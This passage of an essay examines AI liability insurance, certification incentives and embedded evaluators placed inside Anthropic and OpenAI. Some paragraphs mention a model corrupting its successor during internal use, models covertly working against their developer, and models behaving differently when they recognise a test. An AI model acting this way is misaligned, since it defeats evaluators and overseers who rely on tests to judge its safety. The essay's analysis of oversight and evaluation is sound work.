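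Insurance could also make suppliers careless, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the underwriter's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness.

Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and a precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. The table shows how much the precaution would save the supplier on average.

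| Supplier | Yearly saving | Takes the precaution? |
|--|--|--|
| Uninsured, with plenty of money | $250,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $5 million | $25,000 | No |
| Insured, same premium whatever it does | Nothing | No |
| Insured, premium falls in line with the risk | $250,000 | Yes |

The poorer supplier neglects the precaution because it can't lose more than it has. Insurance corrects this if the underwriter checks whether the supplier has taken the precaution and charges a lower premium if it has. With a flat premium, insurance makes the richer supplier less careful and doesn't change the poorer one's behavior.

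Underwriters have other ways to encourage care. They can make the supplier pay the first part of every loss, monitor its work, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, or fund safety research. But Trout also reviews cases in which insurers underpriced coverage to win business, or encouraged clients to treat compliance as a formality and hide information. An underwriter that spends a lot on testing may lose its clients to one that asks fewer questions.

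Good data on past losses would help insurers price coverage for newcomers. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests classifying AI incidents by what failed, who was harmed and which control limited the damage. Underwriters that shared such data could base a newcomer's premium on the controls it uses, even if it had no claims history.

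Trout expects insurance to add least for small risks and accidents that hurt customers, where market pressure is strongest, and most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. But policies typically exclude such catastrophes, and one that covered them would cap the payout. If a disaster would cause $10 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $50 million, the precaution in the example is worth $50 million a year to the world but still only $250,000 to the underwriter.

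For this reason, Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance by itself. Trout proposes that governments require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' carelessness and have reason to support strict checks. A developer could not meet the requirement just by setting up its own insurer. Trout also finds that the scheme would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or placed all liability on them.

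A mutual insurer is probably the most promising way to make insurance pay for work on severe risks, but it wouldn't do much to open the market. A few large developers would own the mutual, so a newcomer that grew big enough to need cover would have to buy it from its rivals. The government would have to make sure that those rivals judged the newcomer by its risk.

### Evaluators inside the developers

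Some of the worst failures could happen before a model has any customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tries to corrupt its successor while its developer is still using it internally. Outsiders who test only the finished model would miss this, as would any underwriter that relied on their tests.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it easier for METR to turn down a developer's terms, though much depends on who the funders are.

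Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

Those categories can cover a lot. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's track record.

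Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that they shouldn't. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government inspector. METR's willingness to disclose the redactions partly answers these concerns, but METR still can't make Anthropic change course.

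OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from that announcement, the assessors' statements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable condition |
|--|--|--|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
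| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |

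OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including any the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management.

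Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But according to Mowshowitz, Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that affects Apollo's conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

These evaluators examine severe risks much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 does. They don't produce the evidence an insurer would use to choose a claims assistant, which may be why nonprofits, rather than customers, do so much of the work. A small developer is also unlikely to get a team of six to work inside the company for months. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, the team would cost $1.8 million a year, more than many start-ups earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access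 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a point from Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Evaluators could run a repeatable test for a start-up for far less.

A small developer whose models can't do anything very dangerous may not need evaluators embedded in the company. But if governments or large buyers began to require them of every developer, those that already had them would gain another advantage.

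### Choosing an easy examiner

A supplier that pays for its own certificate has a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Even if all certifiers are strict, a careless supplier may eventually pass by applying to several. If five certifiers each pass 10% of careless suppliers, and their mistakes are independent, a careless supplier that applies to all five has a 41% chance of at least one pass. If the insurer sees only the pass, a certificate that was as strong evidence as seven good quarters is now weaker evidence than three.

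Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser sees a similar danger with AIUC-1, because suppliers choose their auditors and auditors want repeat business. AIUC also accredits those auditors, and its staff help applicants fix problems before the audit. E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, advertises that every client it has guided through ISO/IEC 42001 certification passed at the first attempt. Those clients may have been well prepared, or their audits may have been easy, and a buyer can't tell which.

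AIUC's defence is that it would lose money by insuring bad agents. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, featuring AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes this as the tester having "skin in the game". The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 a year from a careless supplier that is one percentage point more likely than a careful one to cause a $50 million claim. If AIUC bore the whole loss, the extra risk would cost it $500,000 a year on average, so it should turn the supplier away. But AIUC arranges insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where many underwriters share risks. If others bore 90% of the loss, the extra risk would cost AIUC $50,000 a year, and it would profit from accepting the supplier.

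Buyers could reduce the problem by taking the choice of certifier away from suppliers. eBay judged all sellers by one set of rules, and Acea, the Italian utility, assigned its inspectors at random. A group of insurers could do the same for claims assistants and share the cost, so start-ups wouldn't have to pay the fixed cost of certification. Requiring suppliers to disclose failed certification attempts would also help.

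### Improving only what counts

Suppliers may also raise their scores without making their products safer. In a study cited by Elfenbein and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals might turn away very sick patients to protect their grades on New York's published report cards. An AI supplier could similarly have its assistant transfer every difficult call to a person and earn an excellent record on the easy calls that remain.

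Scores can still do some good. Jin and Leslie found that after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, fewer people fell ill from food. Acea's contractors reduced blackouts even though nobody was scoring them on blackouts. In both cases, inspectors checked things that caused the harm, such as dirty kitchens and careless work on cables. A certifier that doesn't know which precautions prevent the worst AI failures could reward the wrong ones for years.

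Testing AI is harder than inspecting restaurants in one respect, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found this in earlier work with OpenAI. AIUC changes its scenarios every quarter, which makes it harder for suppliers to train for the test but doesn't prevent a model from recognising it. Evaluators inside a developer can also look for the misbehaviour they test for in records of the model's ordinary work. An insurer can do this on a smaller scale by checking real calls, but only after letting the newcomer answer some.
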